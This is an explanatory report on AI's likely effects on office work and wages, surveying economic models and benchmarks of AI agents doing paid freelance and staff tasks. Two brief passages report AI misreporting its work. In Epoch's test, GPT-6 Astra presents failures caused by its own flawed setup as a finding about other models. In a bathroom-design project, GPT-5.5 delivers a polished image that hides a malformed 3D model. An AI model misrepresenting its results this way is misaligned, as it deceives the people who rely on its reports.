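The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly even if models improve quickly. They see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internet than a runaway superintelligence, according to Authors Alliance's notice for a January 2026 podcast recording with Kapoor (*Future Knowledge live recording*, 2026).

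In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion starts with early users, who might build simple apps for themselves, and continues as people and organisations adapt. Each stage moves at its own pace. A model can improve in months, while a firm may need years to change who does what and who answers for mistakes. Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

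Adoption so far supports this view. In mid-2026, people used AI for only about a tenth of the US work it could affect. But office software can spread faster than electricity did, because factories had to install wiring and motors, while most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. The view is better at explaining why adoption lags than at predicting how long the lag will last.

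Acemoglu made a similar argument in a July 2026 essay. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation, *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he expects AI to fully replace less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. This is close to his earlier figure of 4.6 percent, but that figure included tasks that people would still do with AI's help. The new forecast covers only full replacement, so it leaves room for AI to assist with much more work.

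Acemoglu's example in the essay is the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers gained little from it for two decades, which he attributes to company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. But if the program got one word in twenty wrong, a 200-word letter would have needed about ten corrections. Weak technology may therefore explain part of the delay, and AI companies can improve their technology more quickly than they can change their customers' habits.

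Reliability is also central to Acemoglu's October 2026 writing, which *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects with replies. Acemoglu grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suspects that training has produced "a brittle house of cards" that will fail more often as people demand more of it. He would restrict AI to safe domains. Joshua Gans, also an economist, replies that a system can be both highly capable and distorted, and that people already manage colleagues who have their own distortions. He also argues that confining AI would prevent the experiments through which firms discover what it is good for.

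### Research and the years after 2030

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for leaving out AI's effect on research, and argues that productivity growth could double if AI let more scientific fields make progress with computing power. Korinek and his co-authors include this effect in their Anthropic scenarios and find that it raises output per worker by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work. They regard this figure as a likely lower bound, since their model omits some of the ways in which research and automation speed each other up. Leaving out this effect therefore weakens Acemoglu's ten-year growth forecast more than his estimate of the work AI could take over by 2030.

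The blogger oliviahelens raises a different objection to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also posted on the forum LessWrong. She thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. A slow first decade would fit both their thesis and a much larger change later.

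Faster progress in AI may not settle the argument by itself. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

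## The view that wages will shift to other work

Part of that disagreement is about what happens to the money that automation saves. Customers may pay lower fees, owners may collect higher profits, and AI companies earn revenue. All of them spend some of this money on things that people make or do, which pays wages elsewhere. Many economists therefore expect AI to take over much office work without total pay falling by the same amount. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay gains in other jobs offset office workers' losses.

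### Displacement, lower costs and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu, who is sceptical about profitable automation, also developed a widely used model of this process with the economist Pascual Restrepo. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) divides production into tasks done by either people or machines. When machines take over a task, workers receive a smaller share of the industry's earnings, which is called the displacement effect. Automation also lowers costs, so the industry may sell more and need more of the work that people still do. Industries also create new tasks for people, which always raises labour's share and the demand for workers. This is called the reinstatement effect.

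New tasks and productivity growth don't automatically offset the displacement of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower US employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

### How much demand has to grow

Suppose a bookkeeping firm sells 100 jobs a year at $100 each and spends all the money on wages. AI then does half of the tasks at a tenth of their former cost. Each job now costs $50 in wages and $5 in AI, or $55 in total. If competition brings the price down to $55 and hourly wages stay the same, the firm must sell 200 jobs to keep its wage bill at $10,000.

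The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is constant, a price cut from 100 to 55 multiplies sales by 100/55 raised to the power of the elasticity. For sales to double, the elasticity must be ln 2 ÷ ln(100/55), or about 1.16.

| Price elasticity | Jobs sold | Wages | AI company's revenue | Customers' total spending |
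|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 | 135 | $6,742 | $674 | $7,416 |
| 1 | 182 | $9,091 | $909 | $10,000 |
| 1.16 | 200 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | 331 | $16,529 | $1,653 | $18,182 |

The wage bill falls by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 65 percent at 2. In every case with AI, wages are 91 percent of customers' spending, so their spending has to grow by 10 percent to keep the wage bill the same.

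Even at 0.5, the economy as a whole loses less pay than the bookkeepers do, because customers can spend the $2,584 they save on other things. If 60 percent of that spending reaches workers, roughly labour's share of income in rich economies, other industries pay about $1,550 more in wages. That is just under half of the $3,258 that the bookkeepers lose.

The required elasticity also depends on how much AI saves. If AI cost 80 percent as much as the labour it replaced, the price would fall only to $90, and the elasticity would have to be about 6.6. Wages therefore suffer most when AI is barely cheaper than staff. In June 2026 Patel discussed such a case with the economists Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Phil Trammell, of Epoch AI. All three thought it unlikely to last, because AI good enough to replace whole professions would probably also be much cheaper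 than people. The cost of checking AI's work could still keep the savings small for some time.

Nobody knows the elasticity for most office services, and Imas told Patel that economists lack good data on it. When food gets cheaper, demand for it grows little because people can eat only so much. Software may be different, since cheaper programming makes many new uses worthwhile. But a small company needs only one set of annual accounts, no matter how little they cost. Demand also takes time to respond, so wages could fall before cheaper services attract enough new customers.

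### New occupations

David Autor and Neil Thompson, both of MIT, think people are bad at imagining the work that new technology creates. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they report that about 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. Autor and Thompson argue that people who assume there is only so much new expertise to learn are repeating the old mistake of assuming there is only so much work to do.

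But the historical pace is slow compared with some forecasts for AI. Sixty percent over 78 years averages less than 1 percent of jobs a year. Anthropic's assumptions imply that AI would automate 9 percent of all US work by 2030 in the substantial scenario and 27 percent in the extreme one, or roughly 2.5 and 7.5 percent a year. New specialties would have to appear about three to ten times as fast as before to replace that much work on their own. AI might speed up their creation, but it might also become able to do the new tasks soon after people learn them.

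New work often goes to different people, too. Autor and Thompson note that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers. Imas gave the example of US telephone operators. Companies automated their work between 1920 and 1940, and the operators found other jobs, but at lower pay. Total wages can recover in such a case even if the displaced workers' pay never does.

### Which part of a job AI takes

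Automation raises pay and reduces employment in some occupations and does the reverse in others. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute the difference to whether automation takes over an occupation's easier or harder tasks. When it takes over the easier ones, the remaining work demands more skill, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. When it takes over the harder ones, more people can do the job, so employment grows and pay falls.

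Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Accounting software took over routine bookkeeping and left clerks with the problems that required judgment. Inventory clerks were left mostly with counting and stocking after software took over their calculations and record-keeping. The table gives their estimates of employment and inflation-adjusted hourly pay. The last column multiplies the two, assuming that hours per worker did not change.

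| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Change in wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 | +139% |

Employment of accounting clerks fell by nearly a third, but the occupation's wage bill barely shrank. Total US employment grew by more than half over the same period, so the clerks' wage bill fell far behind the rest of the economy's.

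Autor and Thompson tested whether the pattern holds more widely by comparing task descriptions for 303 US occupations from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each description were. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's required expertise went with an 18 percent rise in its wages, and employment tended to fall.

This is good evidence that counting automated tasks isn't enough to predict pay. The explanation is less certain, because Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above one. They acknowledge that accounting clerks may instead have lost jobs because customers needed a limited amount of bookkeeping. Online shopping could also explain some of the growth in inventory jobs.

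The theory predicts that AI will affect workers in the same profession differently. Senior programmers hand routine code to AI and spend more time on design, which should raise their pay. Writing that code is the skilled part of a junior programmer's job, so junior pay should fall, although more people could enter the field. In medicine, AI diagnosis could reduce doctors' pay and raise nurse practitioners' pay if the law lets nurse practitioners do more. Such changes move wages between workers, but total wages could still rise or fall.

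Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's. They are less sure about 2040 and 2050, and take seriously the possibility that human labour will eventually lose its scarcity value.

### Work that people value because a person does it

Imas thinks some work could keep its value even if machines can do it equally well. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this the relational sector, which covers goods and services whose buyers care that a person was involved. A doctor might let AI handle the records and the diagnosis but still explain the results to the patient and offer support. If patients will pay more to have that conversation with a human, the doctor's job belongs partly to this sector.

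Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40 percent of US workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Food became cheaper, and people spent much of the savings on other things. He cites the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. As AI makes people richer, he expects them to spend more on teaching, care, therapy, hospitality and other personal services. These already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, roughly 30 percent of all jobs.

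Imas and his colleagues also asked people to bid for art prints. When a print was the only copy rather than one of many, bids rose by 44 percent for human-made work and by 21 percent for AI-made work. The experiment supports the idea that people value human involvement, but they are especially likely to value it in art, and few customers would pay extra for a person to reconcile their bank statements.

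Imas claims only that labour's share of income will not shrink to zero, not that it will stay at its current level. Some of the wages that shift to other work would remain in the white-collar total, since the ILO counts teachers, doctors and nurses as professionals. Much of the rest would go to hospitality, childcare and other work outside that total.

Trammell shows how this could make labour's share rise even with very capable machines. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he considers people who get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and human work, L, according to this formula:

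u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human work, but each additional unit adds less than the one before. If there is always one unit of human work per person, workers receive 9 percent of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods and 52 percent when there are five. With ten units, workers receive 99 percent, because machine-made goods are then so plentiful that people spend almost nothing on them.

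But Trammell does not expect this, because the formula describes a fixed set of goods and inventors keep adding new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead people bought cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. With AI, new products could appear even faster. People also have limited time, so an hour with a human performer may lose its appeal as machine-made entertainment improves.

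Imas considers performers the wrong comparison and points to doctors and teachers instead. Medicine and teaching employ far more people than singing does. But for most of history no machine could do that work, so past spending on it doesn't show how much people would pay for a human once a machine could do it equally well. Trammell's objection is also strongest over the long run, when AI has had time to invent many new goods. It doesn't settle how much work people could move into over the next decade.

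### When AI can do all essential work

Noah Smith makes a different case for human pay in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on his economics blog, Noahpinion. Even if AI were better at every job, its owners would have to choose where to use a limited supply of computing power. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in a medical appointment, where a human doctor produces $200, but it produces $2,000 in electrical engineering. Its owner therefore uses it for engineering and leaves the appointment to the doctor.

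Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees that computing has other uses but finds that the cost of computing caps wages. He assumes that AI with enough computing power can do all work, including physical work through machines, and that computing power grows without limit. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, which is probably true of energy production, deliveries and science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it. Restrepo's possible examples include design, customer support and judging court cases, all of which are office work.

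If machines expanded everything except one bottleneck task, that task would become increasingly valuable until firms found it worthwhile to use computing power for it. Firms therefore end up automating all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. Firms may leave some supplementary work to people because computing power is worth more elsewhere.

From then on, a worker's wage can be no higher than the value of the computing needed to replace her. If the computing needed to replace an accountant could otherwise produce $60,000 of output a year, no employer would pay an accountant more than $60,000 a year. Smith expects this ceiling to keep rising, because computing's other uses would become more valuable as the economy grows. In Restrepo's model, the ceiling settles at a fixed level because machines can expand all essential work together.

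As machines supply more computing, labour's share of income falls even if pay does not. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing. If machines supply another 100 units, workers can receive at most half of total income. If machines supply 9,900 units, that limit falls to 1 percent.

Total wages in Restrepo's model still end up at least as high as before AI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so the new economy must pay them at least as much in total. But individual workers can lose. If AI's limited abilities hold back automation, pay in an occupation can drop suddenly when AI learns the last remaining task in that occupation. If computing is scarce, the change is more gradual.

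The model includes no dates. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10 quadrillion and 1 quintillion operations a second, and that the world's computers can perform about 1 sextillion. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as those computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would match the brains' total in about 16 years. But AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do a particular job, so the ceiling could affect some occupations much sooner.

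### How wages could fall below subsistence

Restrepo's result for total wages depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce resources. Matthew Barnett, who wrote for Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, drops that condition in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He argues that AI able to do every job would act like an enormous increase in the number of workers. If land, energy or factories did not grow as quickly, each additional worker would produce less, and wages would fall.

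He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AI increases the supply of labour tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by 21 percent. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages halve.

Better technology can prevent these losses. In this example, doubling productivity would cancel even the effect of thousandfold growth. Barnett therefore thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years after such AI arrives. He expects them to fall eventually because technological progress has physical limits, while AI systems could keep multiplying. In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce. AI needs only energy and hardware,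 so wages could stay below that level.

Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are his own guesses, not results of the formula. He also thinks people might live well on investments, government payments or charity even if wages fell that low.

### Whether enough computing can replace a person

Imas differs from Restrepo and Barnett mainly over whether machines can replace people in all work that buyers value. Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for any lack of human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and he doubts that patients would insist on a human. Imas thinks a human's involvement can be part of what the customer is buying, in which case a machine that does the same thing is a worse product. Barnett concedes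 that a preference for hiring people could keep wages up.

If Restrepo is right, the cost of computing limits what anyone can earn, but if Imas is right, pay for some work can keep rising as people get richer. Even then, total wages would keep pace with the economy only if people kept spending a large share of their money on that work, and Trammell doubts they would.

Imas proposes testing this by offering customers the same service with and without a human doing a particular task, and measuring how much more they would pay for the human. He told Patel that economists don't yet have the data to say in which jobs customers would pay more.

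## How much paid work current systems can complete

AI can take over paid work only if an employer or client would accept the result. Several groups test this by giving AI agents the kind of work people are paid to do and judging what they produce. In November 2026, the best model completed 41 percent of the freelance projects in one test. In another test that month, no model met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own staff. The two results are compatible because the tests contain different work and define success differently.

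### The Remote Labor Index

The freelance test is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built with Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and ruled out 21 that didn't suit a standard test. They recruited 358 freelancers with long records on the site and bought 550 samples of their past work, for an average of $41 each. They discarded more than half, mostly because files were missing or the work was unsuitable, and added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that AI companies can't train on them.

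Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and the finished product that a professional delivered. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes three of the ten public projects. One freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another took 30 hours to arrange the song "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The third took 22 hours to produce pictures of possible interiors for an apartment.

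Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The median price was $200 and the average was about $600. In total, clients paid $143,991 for over 6,000 hours of work, or roughly $20 to $24 an hour, well below the cost of a typical American office worker.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files, works alone and hands in its own version. Three people then compare it with the freelancer's version from the position of a reasonable client. The AI's work passes if a majority decide that it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that such a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

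The rating scale has no category for work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but good enough for the client. Some clients would accept such work at a lower price, so the automation rate may understate how much AI work they would buy. The judges' 94.4 percent agreement is also weaker evidence of reliable ratings than it seems, because judges who reject almost everything will usually agree by chance. Two people who each accepted a random 3 percent of the work would agree about 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI's work became more complex.

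In the first results, Manus, an AI agent from Butterfly Effect, did best of six systems but completed only 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. These were mostly small jobs, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2 percent of what clients had paid for the whole set. The judges found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the AI systems' work, missing parts in 35.7 percent and corrupted files in 17.6 percent. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In another project, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The agents did best at sound editing, logos, report writing and code for interactive charts.

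Jones (2025) reported these results in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* as evidence against the idea that AI could replace people at work. But the researchers also compared the AI systems' attempts with each other and found that newer models generally came closer to acceptable work, even on tasks that all of them failed.

### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

Scores have since risen about sixteenfold. The table below uses results published by the Center for AI Safety up to July 2026 and November figures from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its newest model. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

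| Results published | System | Automation rate | Projects completed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
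| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5's score was at first slightly higher. According to a July article on the Chinese news site ifeng, US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, and the model had completed 16.1 percent of them. If it had failed all the other 22, its score would have been 14.6 percent.

Part of the early rise came from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had only one hour per project and little of the software the work required. Some had to use a separate video generator that couldn't render text accurately, so their scores partly reflected the generator's weaknesses. The testers extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 4 percent.

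The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the setup changed again for the July tests. The Center ran each model in its developer's own coding agent and let it see the screen, click and type. The agents had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center also added a second AI agent as a critic. The critic opened the files, took screenshots, checked the work against the brief and sent it back for changes until it found no more faults or the budget ran out.

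It's impossible to say exactly how much of the increase from 4.2 percent to 8.3 percent came from the setup and how much from the newer model. The comparison is cleaner within the July tests, where Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in a similar setup. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but the Center had chosen both budgets so that the agents would seldom run out.

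Anthropic may have used a different setup in November, so the increase from 15.8 to 41.3 percent isn't a perfect comparison either. But Anthropic's own table lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9 percent and Fable 5.2 at more than twice that, so the change of model probably explains most of the latest increase.

The top score has doubled about every three months since October 2025. It can double only once more before it reaches the maximum, and the remaining projects may be harder for AI than the ones it has completed.

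The number of hours a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. When the Center for AI Safety compared the two across the freelance projects, AI's success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a person had needed. In programming, by contrast, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI as well, and researchers often describe a model by the length of task it can finish. In the freelance projects, AI could finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours, but it struggled to transcribe music or try out a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

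### Why the judges are human

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center also built an AI judge. It inspected both versions in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its overall pass rate on four older systems matched the human judges' 3.3 percent. They then used it on two newer models.

| Model | Passed by human judges | Passed by AI judge |
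|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Across a range of reasonable settings, the AI judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of about 3 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5, but it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI judge can therefore show which of two models is better, but not how much work either can complete.

AI's work can deceive a judge. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced it was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file and examining its shapes, and today's AI agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

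Employers who want AI to check AI's work have the same problem. In the July tests, the critic agent inspected drafts before the agents handed them in, but human judges still rejected 84 percent of Fable 5's projects.

The original human judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes checking each project. At that rate, one judge could review all 240 in about 46 hours, less than 1 percent of the time the freelancers spent doing the work. But the judges had the freelancer's finished version to compare against, which a real client would not, and they only had to accept or reject the work. Repairing it would take much longer.

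### Epoch's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI tested AI on work its own employees do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would receive. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

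Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of these requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if a person had handed it in.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and had more trouble with work that required judgment. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own setup had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from but produced a cluttered chart, where an Epoch designer had made a simple one.

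Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard. OpenAI had just released GPT-6.2 Astra, promising "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

AI can score 65 percent without completing any tasks. Suppose every research report has to meet 20 requirements and AI meets 13 of them. Each report scores 65 percent, but an employee still has to find and correct seven faults before Epoch can publish it. The unmet requirements may also be the hardest ones. Hong and colleagues found that AI could suggest promising research topics but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

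Meeting more requirements doesn't always make the work better as a whole, either. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scored 66.1 percent against the criteria and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2 percent, but Opus 5.5 had the higher Elo rating, which is based on direct comparisons between models.

The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, credits a model for each project that passes, however many others fail. Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects and failed 141. Epoch was testing whether a model could meet its standard reliably, and one that failed more than half of its assignments would not qualify. The work also differs, since a freelancer usually gets a complete brief for a single product, while Epoch's tasks require a model to find background information, follow the organisation's style and decide what is worth saying.

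Epoch's results are a useful warning about high scores, but 11 tasks at one research group can't represent all office work. The choice of tasks also makes AI look somewhat less useful to Epoch than it is. Before the October test, the researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now automates part of that work. AI can therefore start taking over some of an employer's work even if it fails every task in the employer's test.

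In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work with AI, and it failed every task. One task was to rebuild an interactive web page for a complex economic model. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho gave AI a 10 percent chance of doing this on the first try by the end of 2026 and a 50 percent chance by late 2027. He expected AI to take longer to write a publishable article, reaching a 50 percent chance around the end of 2028 even with two rounds of comments from colleagues.

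### Tests closer to ordinary office work

The Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video and 3D models because judges must see or hear the quality of the finished work. Most white-collar pay goes to people who do other work, and two other tests come closer to it. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, chosen because much of their work is digital, in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. Experts then compare the AI's answer with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. They don't have to say which requirements the AI's answer met.

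APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the recruitment and AI training company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its tasks include working out what shareholders would receive if a company became a real estate investment trust. The AI has to find the right documents among duplicates, unfinished projects and files about other clients. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts. This leaves less room for error than judging whether a client would like a design, so the problems with AI judges are probably smaller here.

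Brand and Burnham compared the three tests in February 2026:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Design, video, 3D models | Research and writing | Banking, consulting, law |
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges | People | Experts in the field | AI |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

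In the same month, the best score was 4 percent on one test of paid work and 74 percent on another, GDPval. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent consisted of 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. The difference between the tests shows how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. AI was much better at text than at images, sound and 3D models. GDPval also supplies all the information a task needs or lets the model search the web for it, so the model doesn't have to work through an untidy office file system.

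Both scores are now old. The top score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen tenfold, and leading models have almost certainly also improved on the other two tests. In February, Brand and Burnham already thought GDPval was close to being unable to distinguish the best models from one another.

GDPval also has flaws. More than half of its tasks depend on live web research, and about 5 percent ask for a forecast or analysis of a period that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. APEX-Agents probably has the opposite bias, because its tasks were revised to make them harder for AI.

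Neither score converts directly into a share of wages. GDPval has 30 tasks for every occupation, regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn, and it doesn't measure how often each task comes up. A model could win three quarters of the comparisons and still be unable to do the tasks that take up most paid hours.

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to GDPval for a different reason. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that fields should not be chosen by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it. This selection makes sense for tracking the progress of the best models, but an estimate of how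 much of the whole wage bill AI could reach must also cover government offices and estate agents, which GDPx deliberately excludes.

### What the tests leave out

The Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents all give an AI one set of instructions and grade one set of results. Brand and Burnham point out that people seldom work this way. Workers ask what the client wants, show a draft, and start again when the budget changes. They also know things that nobody writes into a brief, such as which customer complained last year or what the company plans to stop selling. The test data is also tidier than most real data because its creators have removed names and business secrets.

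A newer test, ORGWorld, covers some of this by putting models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they must follow company rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. The wide gap suggests the best models have only recently become able to do this kind of work. Still, a simulated day is short compared with the months an employee takes to learn a job, and errors that do little harm in one day can build up over time.

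Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. But Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, adds that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. Several kinds of office work remain outside all of the tests above:

- live conversations with real people, such as sales calls, negotiations and tutoring
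- work that depends on human colleagues, such as running a project or settling a dispute between departments
- hiring, training and supervising staff
- work whose quality becomes clear only after weeks or months, such as improving a website's position in search results or choosing a business strategy
- work with confidential records in a company's own systems
- taking legal responsibility for a result, as an accountant does by signing a tax return

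Mazeika and colleagues excluded several of these so that every agent would face the same project and every judge could see the result at once. They acknowledge that a system could complete all 240 projects and still do worse than people at the excluded work.

High scores would still matter for these jobs. Brand and Burnham expect AI that mastered such tests to change other professions much as coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time producing documents, designs and calculations, and more time deciding what to ask for and checking the results.

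## How task exposure is converted into a share of wages

Tests of AI agents don't show how much employers pay for the kinds of work they cover. To estimate how much pay AI could reach, researchers usually take five steps:

1. Take the tasks that O*NET lists for an occupation.
2. Label each task according to whether AI could do it or speed it up.
3. Weight the tasks by how much of the job they make up, and add up the weights of the exposed ones. The sum is the occupation's exposure score.
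4. Multiply the score by the number of people in the occupation and by their average pay.
5. Add up the results for all occupations and divide by the total wage bill.

If N is the number of people in an occupation, W is their average annual pay and E is the exposure score, then:

exposed share of wages = Σ(N × W × E) ÷ Σ(N × W)

N and W come from official surveys. The labels and the weights are judgments, and they cause most of the disagreement between estimates.

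### The labels in GPTs are GPTs

The standard labels come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI. They asked whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. Quality is equal, by their definition, if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. There are three possible answers:

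- **No exposure (E0):** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **Direct exposure (E1):** the model alone, in a chat window, at least halves the time.
- **Exposure with added software (E2):** the model alone isn't enough, but software built on top of it could halve the time. This group includes tasks that need AI to handle images.

Eloundou and colleagues combined the labels into three scores. People with experience reviewing OpenAI's models did most of the human labelling, and an early version of GPT-4 labelled the tasks separately.

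| Score | Formula | Average occupation, human labels | Average occupation, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 14% | 14% |
| Beta | E1 + half of E2 | 30% | 34% |
| Zeta | E1 + E2 | 46% | 55% |

Alpha is the lower bound and zeta is the upper bound. Beta counts tasks that need added software at half weight, because somebody still has to invest in that software.

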